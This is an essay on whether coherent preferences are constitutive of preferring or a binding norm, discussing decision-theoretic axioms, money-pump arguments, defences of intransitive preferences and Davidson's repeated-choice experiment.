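# Is Coherence of Preferences Part of Being Motivated, or a Norm That Binds Agents?

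## What coherent preferences are, and what the two answers claim

Preferences are coherent when they fit together, whatever they are preferences for. Decision theory, the formal study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices relate to one another, gives exact conditions for this fit. Some philosophers hold that meeting these conditions is part of having preferences at all, while others hold that the conditions are standards that agents ought to meet and often fail to.

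*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on economic method, describes Yolanda, who prefers blueberries to strawberries. If she also prefers cherries to blueberries, she ought to prefer cherries to strawberries. Suppose she does prefer cherries to blueberries, but she also prefers strawberries to cherries, says so calmly, and takes the strawberries whenever someone offers her that pair.

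One reaction is to deny that these are really her preferences. Perhaps she is teasing, or her tastes shift between offers, or she picks without ranking the fruits at all. Another reaction is to accept that she has the three preferences but say that she ought not to. People who react in the first way treat coherence as part of what preferring is, while critics treat it as a demand and then have to explain why it binds Yolanda. The two reactions also conflict, since a person who has no preferences has none to criticise.

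### The preference relation

A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another and tends to move the agent to choose the higher-ranked one. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition equate preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that one option is more desirable than another. Such a judgment explains the choice but is distinct from it.

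The formal theory starts from weak preference. A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. Three further notions follow from it:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B: the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and does not rank B at least as high as A.
- Indifference, A ∼ B: the agent ranks each at least as high as the other.
- A preferential gap: the agent ranks neither at least as high as the other.

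Indifference and a gap in preferences can feel alike, but we can distinguish them by slightly improving one option. Suppose someone feels no pull either way between a job in Leeds and a job in Lisbon, and her preferences are otherwise coherent. If she is indifferent, a slightly higher salary in Leeds should make her prefer Leeds. If she is still just as undecided after the raise, she has a gap.

### Four axioms and a theorem

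Completeness means that for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, an agent with complete preferences would either prefer one or be exactly indifferent.

Yolanda breaks transitivity, the condition that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, someone with transitive preferences who likes cherries at least as much as blueberries, and blueberries at least as much as strawberries, likes cherries at least as much as strawberries.

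The other two axioms concern gambles. Let {pA, (1−p)C} be a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Independence is the condition that if A ≽ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C}, for any C and any p. For example, if someone's preferences satisfy Independence and they like tea at least as much as coffee, they also like a coin toss between tea and water at least as much as a coin toss between coffee and water.

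Continuity is the condition that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B. A traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam might be indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam.

Some of these conditions are more disputed than others. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality governs only the judgments an agent actually makes and does not oblige her to make one about every pair. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps could be filled without breaking any condition that rationality does require. Continuity looks doubtful when one of the outcomes is death, since many people say that they would accept no chance of dying for $10. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy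 points out, the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

Independence has a counterexample that is harder to dismiss, which the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, the safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100. The second choice is the same, except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing on either option. Many people choose the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. Ending up with nothing seems worse to them when they could have had $2,400 for sure.

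But the two choices differ only in tickets 35 to 100, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes. Independence therefore requires a person to rank the safe and risky options the same way in both choices, according to how they rank the prizes on tickets 1 to 34. This rules out the switch. It remains open whether the switch is a failure of coherence or only a breach of one theory of how to treat risk. Cozic (2025), in *In what sense is normative decision theory a theory of rationality?*, asks whether independence is a requirement of coherence at all. Transitivity is the less contested example, though it too has critics.

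John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what the four axioms achieve together. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. An agent's preferences over these satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that for any lotteries L and M

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σ pᵢ u(Oᵢ).

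Here pᵢ is the probability that L yields outcome Oᵢ, and EU(L), the expected utility of L, is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing a zero and a unit fixes the utilities. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, the traveller's indifference puts Bangkok at ¾; on a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would get 4. An observer can then describe the traveller as maximising expected utility. This description does not imply that she calculates anything, or that utility is a further good she seeks.

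The theorem alone gives nobody a reason to satisfy the axioms. Under the theorem, an agent's preferences obey the axioms if and only if they maximise the expectation of some function, but this doesn't show that an agent whose preferences do neither has done anything wrong. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, concludes that the theorem provides a second way to state the norm "maximise expected utility", so the debate over whether it is a genuine norm can turn to the axioms. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves Yolanda with a sure loss even though each trade is acceptable by her own preferences.

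Economists disagree about what the axioms are for. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* contrasts two standard textbooks. Hal Varian presents the axioms as assumptions about the preferences people actually have, while Andreu Mas-Colell and his co-authors present completeness and transitivity as what makes preferences rational.

### Coherence and good reasons

A coherent agent may still want dreadful or pointless things. In the same chapter, a character called Peter prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to a portion of carrots. On its own, this preference is consistent with the economist's model of rational choice. It becomes a problem only if Peter also prefers being healthy to being ill.

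Philosophers distinguish structural rationality, which concerns whether attitudes cohere with one another, from substantive rationality, which concerns whether they respond properly to the reasons there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the difference with Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he has good reason to hold, but they can agree, without knowing anything about his evidence or circumstances, that he should not hold both.

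Some philosophers want to explain structural failures by substantive ones. They propose that incoherence matters because it guarantees that at least one of the attitudes lacks adequate support. Yolanda's case seems to be a problem for this proposal, because it is hard to see what reason forbids preferring cherries to blueberries, blueberries to strawberries, or strawberries to cherries. If each preference is permissible on its own, any fault of hers lies in the combination, and she could correct it by dropping any one of the three. Defenders can reply that the reasons for a preference depend on the person's other preferences, but this reintroduces something very like a coherence requirement.

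### Two pairs of terms

A constitutive claim is about what it takes to be a certain kind of thing. Having three sides is constitutive of being a triangle, so a four-sided figure is not a triangle, even a defective one. A normative claim is about how something ought to be, and it leaves room for falling short. A clock that runs ten minutes slow is still a clock, but a poor one. The two kinds of claim can be connected, since the standard the slow clock fails to meet comes with being a clock.

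A constitutive claim does not automatically support a conclusion about a person. The philosopher John Broome argues that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". If he is right, strawberries cannot be better than cherries if cherries are better than blueberries and blueberries are better than strawberries. But it does not follow that nobody can judge otherwise, just as the meaning of "taller than" does not prevent a witness from mixing up the heights of three suspects.

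The other pair of terms comes from Immanuel Kant. A hypothetical imperative depends on what the agent wants. For example, "you should leave by six" no longer applies if the person no longer wants to catch the train. A categorical imperative applies whatever the agent wants. In a 1972 paper on morality, the philosopher Philippa Foot observed that a moral "should" is categorical in this sense, because nobody can rebut it by showing that the act would serve none of his interests or desires.

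Foot then showed how little this establishes. Etiquette requires that an invitation in the third person be answered in the third person, and this rule applies even to people who think it is nonsense or do not care about etiquette. Club rules work the same way. Such rules apply categorically, yet someone who asks why he should bother with them seems to need some further reason. People suppose that moral considerations, by contrast, "necessarily give reasons for acting to any man", as Foot put it.

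So a rule can apply to a person without giving her a reason to follow it. Yolanda's preferences are intransitive whether or not she minds, just as the careless guest's reply may be improper whether or not the guest minds. This does not show that she has reason to change her preferences. A hypothetical norm of coherence is easy to justify. If she wants to keep her money and expects to meet a clever trader, she should avoid having a cycle of preferences that he could exploit. Philosophers disagree about whether any stronger norm holds.

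### Five positions and two tests

The main positions differ on whether an agent can violate the coherence requirement, and on whether it binds an agent who does not care about it, in the sense of giving her a reason to comply.

| Position | Can Yolanda violate the requirement? | Does it bind her if she does not care? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict constitutive view: nothing counts as a set of preferences unless it is coherent | No; she does not have the three preferences she seems to have | The question does not arise |
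| Dispositional constitutive view: having preferences includes a disposition towards coherence | Yes, on occasion, if the disposition is there and fails to operate | The view leaves this open |
| Constitutivism: coherence has authority over agents because of what makes them agents | Yes, as long as she remains an agent | Yes, because she is an agent |
| Independent categorical norm: coherence is a demand in its own right | Yes | Yes, and the demand needs no further ground |
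| Scepticism about coherence: there is no reason to be coherent as such | Yes | No; she has only her reasons for particular attitudes and acts |

The strict constitutive view is a stronger form of the disbelief in Yolanda's preferences. It draws on the practice of inferring what people believe and want from their behaviour. David Lewis held that rational agents act to maximise expected utility given their beliefs and desires, and he treated this principle as close to true by definition. Buchak notes that this creates a tension, because people are intelligible to one another and yet appear to break the axioms, as Allais's subjects do. She adds that a norm nobody could violate would lose its force. Some philosophers argue that coherence requirements in general cannot be violated and, since a genuine requirement must be possible to violate, conclude that there are no such requirements.

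The dispositional view allows that an agent can have incoherent preferences. Worsnip, in *What is (In)coherence?*, holds that attitudes are incoherent when it is partly constitutive of them that anyone who holds them together is disposed, under "full transparency", to give up at least one. Full transparency means that she knows she has the attitudes and is not deceiving herself. To apply this test to Yolanda, we could write her three preferences on one sheet of paper and show it to her. If she is disposed to revise one of them, she did hold all three and they were incoherent, but if she has no such disposition, she did not hold all three to begin with. So the view still rules out a preference cycle that an agent would have no disposition to revise under full transparency.

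That may be too much to rule out. Larry Temkin argues that transitivity can fail when different features matter in different comparisons. Someone he has convinced might examine her own cyclic preferences and keep them, and it would be strange to tell her that she therefore prefers nothing. Fink (2022) also objects, in *What (in)coherence is not*, that Worsnip's account does not cover every combination of attitudes and makes some agents incoherent merely for having a single attitude. These difficulties bear on the exact form of the disposition more than on the idea that preferring involves a disposition.

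A dispositional view is a claim about what preferences are, so someone who holds it can either accept or reject the authority of coherence. Constitutivists accept that authority and try to derive it from agency. Christine Korsgaard holds that there is reason to be coherent because coherence is necessary for being an agent. Buchak's account of action suggests how a standard built into agency could still leave room for failure. On her account, to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, and a person can fail to do what they aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality raises two doubts about every attempt of this kind. Agency may not need as much coherence as constitutivists suppose, since Yolanda seems to manage her shopping without it, and it is not obvious that everyone has reason to be an agent.

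Nicholas Southwood avoids both doubts by not deriving the authority of coherence from anything else. On his view, the fact that a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational is itself a reason to avoid it. He models this on an old reply to people who ask why they should be moral, which is that morality needs no justification from outside itself. The analogy is weak because cruelty to a child strikes almost everyone as something to avoid for its own sake, and a circle of preferences among fruits does not.

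Niko Kolodny, the best-known sceptic, thinks it is fetishistic to pursue coherence for its own sake. He observes that people form beliefs because of the evidence, and do not count a new belief's fit with their old ones as a further reason to hold it. A sceptic can therefore agree that Yolanda is incoherent but deny that this gives her any reason to change. If she should reorder her preferences, the reason will lie in the fruit or in what she will lose by her choices. Sceptics still have to explain why "irrational" sounds like a serious criticism. Kolodny answers that an irrational person goes against what she herself believes she has reason to think or do. This explanation fits someone who believes she ought to stop smoking but does not intend to. It fits Yolanda less well, because she may have no opinion about her reasons for preferring one fruit to another.

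### Learned agents

A learned agent is a system whose dispositions to choose come from training, which adjusts its numerical parameters to reduce a loss or raise a reward. Such an agent raises the question again because its apparent preferences need not have come from reflection, so we cannot assume that it is disposed to repair a cycle in those preferences or that it has any concern for coherence.

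## A person whose preferences run in a circle

The best-known person with a cycle of preferences is an academic choosing between jobs. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, call him Mr. S. and have a department head offer him three posts:

- A: a full professorship paying $5,000
- B: an associate professorship paying $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship paying $6,000

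Mr. S. prefers A to B because the extra prestige outweighs $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because $1,000 outweighs the extra prestige. Unlike Yolanda with her fruit, he has a sensible-sounding reason for each preference. Davidson and his co-authors grant that each reason may be good, but they think no reasons could justify all three preferences together.

The department head then sees that Mr. S. prefers B to C and lets him have B for $25. For another $25 he lets him have A. As Mr. S. walks away satisfied, the department head calls him back, having just realised that Mr. S. would rather have C than A. The three authors credit the story to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

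Frank Ramsey had argued in his 1926 paper "Truth and Probability" that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability also breaks the laws of preference, among which he counted transitivity. A cunning bettor could offer such a person a set of bets that guaranteed that person a loss whatever happened. But Ramsey's first objection was that the person's choices would depend on how the options were presented, which he thought absurd.

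To see how the money pump works, suppose that Mr. S. starts with A and that each trade costs him 1.

| Offer | Post after the trade | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A | C | 1 |
| B in exchange for C | B | 2 |
| A in exchange for B | A | 3 |

He ends with the post he started with and 3 less in money. Since he prefers more money to less, he is worse off by his own standards. The department head can then repeat the process.

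The derivation assumes that Mr. S. prefers each new post by enough to pay for it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, treats this as a requirement of rationality: if you prefer one thing to another, there should be some amount, perhaps tiny, that you would give up to get it. The derivation also assumes that Mr. S. keeps the same preferences as he gets poorer. If losing 2 made him care more about salary, he might refuse to go back to A.

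### What the loss proves

On a pragmatic reading, preference cycles are bad because they lead people to lose something they value. This gives Mr. S. a reason to change his preferences, but only a hypothetical one, which disappears if nobody offers him the trades. The same reasoning would favour keeping the cycle if a donor paid him to keep it. He could also avoid the loss without changing his preferences, by staying out of the department head's office.

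Gustafsson does not rely on this reading. He assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free, and he says his argument is not meant to show that cycles are likely to have bad effects. To extend the verdict beyond the department head's case, he adds the principle that if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He reasons that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on whom you happen to meet.

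This makes the rarity of such department heads irrelevant. But Gustafsson has derived one requirement of rationality from others, and a sceptic like Kolodny can accept the derivation and still ask what reason anyone has to comply with any of these requirements.

Another reading, the dramatising one, is that the loss only displays an inconsistency that was already there. Piper (2014) reads the 1955 paper this way in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*. She takes Mr. S. to be irrational for the same reason whether or not he lets anyone pump him. The order of the paper supports her, because the argument against his preferences comes before the department head takes any money. The paper proposes that a rational choice is an option to which the person prefers no other. Mr. S. cannot make one, because he prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B.

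This argument depends on that definition of rational choice, though not on the money pump. Gustafsson considers a more lenient rule, which excludes an option only if another available option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. Under this rule Mr. S. may take any of the three posts, but he may not pay for A when A is available for free. A defender of cyclic preferences can say that the stricter rule suits only people who have a favourite.

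In an earlier paper (2013), Gustafsson used the stricter rule to argue that the sequence of trades is unnecessary. The department head could offer Mr. S. all three posts at once, and whichever he took, he would be choosing against one of his preferences. Piper replies that the post Mr. S. picks in a single choice is the one he most prefers, so a cycle can appear only over time. She relies on the theory of revealed preference, which she attributes to Davidson and colleagues (1955). But they wrote that it is generally more plausible to treat preferences as dispositions that last over a period, and choices as evidence for them. If so, Mr. S. can have all three preferences at the moment he is offered all three posts.

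### Seeing the trades coming

Mr. S. loses his money because he treats each offer as if it were the only one. Frederick Schick pointed out in 1986 that he need not do this. In Piper's account of Schick's proposal, Mr. S. looks back over his trades, notices the pattern and stops. If he knows in advance which offers are coming, he can also avoid the loss by looking ahead.

The usual method for this is backward induction. You work out what you would do at the last choice, use that prediction to settle the choice before it, and so on back to the present. Suppose Mr. S. knows that the department head will make the three offers in the table and then leave. At the third offer he would pay for A and end up 3 down. So if he accepts the second offer, he will end up with A and 3 less, but if he refuses it, he will keep C and have paid only 1. He prefers C to A, so he would refuse. The first offer is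 therefore a choice between keeping A and getting C for 1. He accepts it and ends up with something he prefers to what he had. Sobel (online 2022), in *Money Pumps*, agrees that someone who uses backward induction is not vulnerable to a pump of this kind.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump that works even against an agent with foresight, in which the would-be exploiter is persistent. Gustafsson works through a pump in which the trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in total, and charges only for the final return to A. That return leaves the agent with A less the fee, or "A minus 1".

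Mr. S. will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because he always prefers what he is offered to what he holds. Suppose he has accepted the first offer and holds C. If he now accepts B, he will end with A minus 1, and if he refuses, he will take B when the department head offers it again. He prefers A minus 1 to B, so he accepts. Suppose instead that he has refused the first offer and still holds A. The department head offers C again. If he accepts, he will end with B, and if he refuses, he will end with C. He prefers B to C, so he accepts. The first offer is therefore a choice between ending with A minus 1 and ending with B. He accepts it and ends up paying for the post he started with, even though he foresaw every step.

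The difficulty with this pump is that Mr. S. has to predict that he would choose rationally even after he had already chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find that assumption implausible and look for pumps that do without it. In the version that Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, Mr. S. again holds A, and the department head announces three offers:

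1. Mr. S. can pay 1 to keep A and end the negotiation.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange A for B and end the negotiation.
3. If he refuses again, he can exchange A for C.

At the third offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. At the second he would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So the first offer amounts to a choice between A minus 1 and B, and he pays. He could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Each choice that backward induction recommends would end the negotiation, so Mr. S. never has to assume that he would choose rationally after a mistake. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays over $1,000,000, provided that small changes in his wealth do not change his cyclic preferences.

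One might object that keeping A for free was never open to Mr. S., since he cannot make his later self turn down B and C. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given Mr. S.'s preferences. But he is criticizing the cyclic preferences rather than the payment, and those preferences are why Mr. S. can't count on himself to refuse.

### Sticking to a plan

Each of these derivations assumes that what it is rational to do now depends only on the options still ahead. Edward McClennen rejected this assumption in a 1990 book on what he called resolute choice. A resolute person sticks to a plan because she has adopted it, even when she would otherwise have chosen differently. If Mr. S. resolves to refuse all three offers and does so, he keeps A and pays nothing.

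Gustafsson asks what is supposed to happen at the third offer, when Mr. S. holds A and prefers C. He distinguishes six answers from the literature and rejects them all. If Mr. S. refuses C while still preferring it, all things considered, he acts against his own preference, which Gustafsson counts as irrational. If adopting the plan changed what he prefers, he escapes the pump by giving up his cyclic preferences, which suggests that the cycle was the problem. If the plan made him unable to accept C, adopting it was an extra option that the original problem did not include.

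Mr. S. might also care about keeping to his plans for its own sake, which would give taking C now a disadvantage it would otherwise lack. Gustafsson replies that having decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it now. He gives a similar reply to someone who hates being pumped. By the time the trader asks for the last payment in the ordinary pump, the chance to keep A for free has gone, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a sunk cost.

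This reply is less secure than the others. Many people value being someone who does what they set out to do, and it isn't obvious that they are making a mistake. Gustafsson acknowledges that he is restricting what people may rationally care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. His argument therefore depends on a claim about which preferences are reasonable, as well as on how preferences fit together. A critic who rejects that claim can keep cyclic preferences without losing money.

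Whether resolute choice solves Mr. S.'s problem depends on how we interpret the money pump. It does if cyclic preferences are bad only because they lose him money, but if the loss was merely a sign that his preferences were inconsistent, resolute choice only hides the inconsistency.

Other critics say that money pumps prove too much. Imagine an endless series of trades, each of which adds a little money to A, but anyone who accepts them all must return everything and pay a fee. Someone who prefers more money to less seems to have a reason to accept every trade, and so end up with a loss. Gustafsson answers that a person who looks ahead could not be required to accept them all, because then accepting the first would amount to choosing the loss. But he concedes that this person has to forgo a sure gain, since wherever they stop, they could have gained more by accepting one more trade. This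 is why Gustafsson treats only exploitation, and not every failure to get something better, as a sign of irrationality.

### Whether a cycle can be rational

Some philosophers think nothing was wrong with Mr. S.'s preferences to begin with. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, defends this view with the case of Fred, who is choosing lunch. He can get pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. A difference of $2 hardly matters to Fred, but a difference of $4 does. For each pair of lunches, Baumann assigns numbers to how much better or worse one is than the other in taste and in price, and Fred prefers the lunch with the positive total.

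| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

All three totals are positive, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. The cycle arises because he cares about two things and his concern about money is non-linear. Paying $4 more is far more than twice as bad for him as paying $2 more. Similarly, one step in rank outweighs $500 for Mr. S., but two steps do not outweigh $1,000.

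Baumann sees nothing irrational in either of these features. He thinks that faulting Fred merely because his preferences are intransitive assumes the point in dispute. He still accepts transitivity where a person cares about only one thing, or where every criterion is linear. Another of his characters, Kurt, cares only about taste, and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. Baumann thinks Kurt is irrational. Yolanda's preferences look like Kurt's if she cares only about taste.

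The natural reply is that Fred should score each lunch on its own, combining taste and price, and then compare the scores. Since the ordering of numbers is transitive, his preferences would be too. Baumann answers that such a score would measure nothing, because an option is desirable only in comparison with others. He concludes that Fred cannot do better, and so it is false that Fred ought to. This conclusion is doubtful, because Fred could decide to count $4 as exactly twice $2 and form his preferences accordingly. Baumann needs to show that Fred would have no reason to do this.

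Baumann also answers the money pump by saying that a rational person would refuse to keep trading once she saw what was happening. If she could not have predicted it, he says, she was only unlucky. These replies work against the simple pump, but in the Upfront Money Pump the agent sees everything in advance and pays anyway, unless she is resolute.

His comparison with indifference is more troubling for defenders of transitivity. Most people are indifferent between two cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar. But someone who takes her coffee unsweetened will not be indifferent between a cup with no sugar and a cup with 10,000 grains. Many philosophers consider this pattern rational, although a trader could lead her from the first cup to the last through a series of swaps, each of which she is indifferent to. Davidson and colleagues had already accepted that if you think the first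 item in such a series is better than the last, you must also think that some two neighbours differ in value, even if you cannot tell which.

Baumann adds that even a successful money pump would show only that Fred's permissible preferences make him irrational in some sense, unavoidably and through no fault of his own. This contradicts Gustafsson's principle that permissible preferences never force anyone into irrationality. The principle is attractive, but we cannot assume it in a dispute over cyclic preferences, because Fred's may be the counterexample.

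### Whether Mr. S. has these preferences at all

Both sides in this dispute assume that cyclic preferences are possible. The pumps can't show that anyone has such preferences, because Gustafsson stipulates that the agent's preferences stay fixed throughout each pump. On the strict constitutive view, nobody has cyclic preferences, so nobody needs an argument against having them. Yet Mr. S. keeps handing over money, and at each step he is moved towards a particular post for a reason he can state. A strict constitutivist has to explain what moves him. The obvious suggestion is that he has three short-lived preferences in succession, each belonging to a coherent ranking that he has abandoned by the time of the next offer.

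Davidson and colleagues saw this possibility in 1955. They noted that if preferences were simply choices, nobody could ever establish how a person ranks more than two options, because the choices happen at different times and each may come from a new ranking. This is one reason they preferred to speak of dispositions. They took Mr. S.'s choices as evidence of a cycle, but said they would reconsider if they learned that he had changed his mind about A and C along the way.

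Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* (2008) that this does not help, because changing your mind after every choice just is having a series of momentary rankings. That is true of people who change their minds. But two people could make the same three choices and differ in what they would have done if the offers had come in a different order. If Mr. S. has a standing cycle, he would pay to exchange A for C as readily before the other trades as after them. If his preferences come and go, there is no reason to expect this. So a strict constitutivist who explains every cycle by changes of mind is making a prediction about people that could be wrong. As Piper notes, the psychologist Amos Tversky admitted that a change of taste can always explain a cycle unless the experimenter repeats the choices.

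Fred's case makes the prediction look risky. One stable way of weighing taste against price produces all three of his preferences, so he can have them all without changing his mind. Gustafsson takes a preference between two options to be a disposition to rank them in a certain way if you were to compare them, and it seems possible to have three such dispositions at once that form a cycle.

Piper's own case against cyclic preferences does not depend on changes of mind. She thinks that to prefer one thing to another is to apply the concept of one thing ranking above another, and that this takes memory. Her example is Horace, who selects F over G and then G over H. We assume that he remembers the first comparison when he makes the second, and that he has a single ranking with F first and H last. We don't conclude that G moved from the bottom of his ranking to the top. According to Piper, in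 ranking F over G and G over H, he also ranks F over H.

Someone who went on to select H over F would be placing F both above and below H. Piper describes a man called Rex who does this because he does not remember his earlier comparisons, and she concludes that he has not ranked the three options at all. She compares such people to a speaker who asserts something and then denies it. The speaker has uttered both sentences, but we may conclude that she has no intelligible belief on the matter. So Piper accepts that people can select things in a circle, but she denies that their selections express genuine preferences.

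This explains how someone's actions can violate transitivity even though no set of genuine preferences does. But the argument fits Rex better than it fits Mr. S., who may remember all his comparisons. His three preferences contradict one another only if preferring A to B and B to C already amounts to preferring A to C, and Baumann would deny that it does. The comparison with contradictory beliefs is also imperfect, because the speaker gives two answers to one question, while Mr. S. gives one answer to each of three questions.

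Piper does make an exception for some people who care about several things. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* (2008), her character Gertrude prefers chocolate ice cream for its sweetness and coffee ice cream for its texture, but has not ranked sweetness against texture. Piper denies that this is a typical cyclical ranking. She cannot use the same exception for Mr. S., although he also cares about two things, rank and salary. Gertrude prefers each flavour only in some respect, whereas Mr. S. has weighed rank against salary for every pair and reached an overall verdict, which is why he is willing to pay.

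Piper supports her view by citing the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote that when he set three supposedly cyclic preferences side by side, he found that at least one of them was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". The words "not any more" fit the dispositional constitutive view better than the strict one. They suggest that Savage had the preference until he looked at all three together and then gave it up, while a strict constitutivist would have to say that he never had it.

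## Davidson's repeated-choice experiment and the idea that coherence makes a preference

Savage gave up one of his preferences after he saw that they formed a cycle. Donald Davidson, who introduced Mr. S. with two coauthors, found that people's cycles can also disappear when nobody points them out. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) describes an experiment he ran with the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith. Subjects chose between the members of every pair in a small set of options, then returned for more sessions with the same pairs. The options were complicated enough to hide the repetition and keep subjects from remembering their earlier choices. Nobody received a payoff until the end, so subjects could not learn by winning or losing.

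In each session, the experimenters looked for cycles, in which a subject chose a over b, b over c, and c over a. Cycles became rarer over time, and after six sessions every subject was close to perfectly consistent. Davidson also pooled each subject's choices from all the sessions and assumed that the subject really preferred whichever member of a pair he had chosen more often. To Davidson's surprise, these preferences contained almost no cycles. He inferred that the subjects had held consistent values from the start and had become better at choosing in line with them. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

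The pooled result is weaker evidence for consistent values than it looks. Suppose a subject wavers between two options for three sessions, then chooses the same one in the last three. If he chose that option even once while wavering, he chose it at least four times out of six. The later sessions could therefore make the totals consistent even if he had no settled preference at the beginning. The evidence would be stronger if the early choices alone pointed to his final ranking. Davidson reports no such comparison and doesn't give the number of subjects. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, remarks that Davidson, his former collaborator, describes the experiment casually, although few questions in psychology have been studied more thoroughly than transitivity.

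Davidson drew a firmer conclusion about decision theory. The theory describes a person's preferences at a single moment, but an experimenter has to ask many questions to discover them, and answering the earlier questions seems to change the later answers.

A theory could try to describe this change. Suppes gives an example from his research on how children learn mathematical concepts. A child who has not yet grasped a concept answers correctly with probability p, and has a probability c of grasping it for good at each trial. Her chance of a correct answer on trial n is then

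1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹.

If p is ½ and c is ⅕, the child's chance of answering correctly rises from 50% on the first trial to about 84% on the sixth. The same model could describe Carlsmith's subjects, as people who settle one comparison after another, only if each comparison had a correct answer to learn. The only obvious candidate for that answer is the choice that fits the ranking the subject eventually settles on.

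### What an experiment on preferences tests

Davidson came to think that experiments like his own could not straightforwardly refute decision theory. He discusses two choices that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave to people in Jerusalem. The first was between $400 for certain and a one-half chance of $1,000. The second was between a one-fifth chance of $400 and a one-tenth chance of $1,000. Almost everyone took the certain $400 in the first and the chance of $1,000 in the second.

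If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u($400) is greater than ½u($1,000). The second implies that ⅒u($1,000) is greater than ⅕u($400), and multiplying both sides by five shows that ½u($1,000) is greater than u($400). No utility function satisfies both conditions. But Tversky pointed out that the contradiction depends on describing the outcomes only by the money won. As with Allais's tickets, winning nothing may seem worse to someone who has turned down a sure sum. If we count winning nothing after turning down a sure sum as a separate outcome with its own utility, the choices fit the theory.

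Davidson thinks we can read a repeated-choice experiment as a test of whether people obey decision theory, or we can assume that they do and read it as a test of a method for identifying their preferences. He says the second reading is at least as plausible as the first. It would be strange to say this about an ordinary empirical theory, so he needs an argument for treating decision theory differently.

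### Preferences as part of a pattern

Davidson's argument begins with how we find out what someone wants. Suppose you offer a woman an apple and a pear, and she points to the apple. He argues that if you record this as a choice of the apple, you are assuming that she meant to point at it, meant the gesture to indicate a choice, and believed it was an apple. If she was only pointing out a wasp, you have learned nothing about which fruit she prefers.

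It is also hard to separate how much people want things from how likely they think those things are. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee calculated how much their subjects valued sums of money by assuming that the subjects knew the odds. Other experimenters used similar bets but assumed that value was proportional to money, and calculated what the subjects thought the odds were. The same choices could support either set of results.

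Ramsey had solved this problem in his 1926 paper. In Davidson's version of the solution, someone chooses between two bets on the weather. One pays $1,000 if it rains and gives her a kick if it doesn't. The other gives her a kick if it rains and pays $1,000 if it doesn't. If she is indifferent between them, and p is her degree of belief that it will rain, then

p·u($1,000) + (1 − p)·u(kick) = p·u(kick) + (1 − p)·u($1,000).

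Since she does not value the money and the kick equally, p must be ½. The experimenter can then use bets on rain to measure how much she values other things, and use those values to measure her other degrees of belief.

This works only if she would also be indifferent with any other pair of prizes, and if her preferences as a whole satisfy a demanding set of conditions, including transitivity. So if we use Ramsey's method to show that she thinks rain is more likely than snow, we commit ourselves to a strong theory about all her choices. Davidson thinks the same is true of understanding what she says, because we cannot work out what her words mean without assuming a lot about what she believes. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, describes how Davidson later tried to work out what a person means, believes and prefers together, using preferences among sentences as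 evidence.

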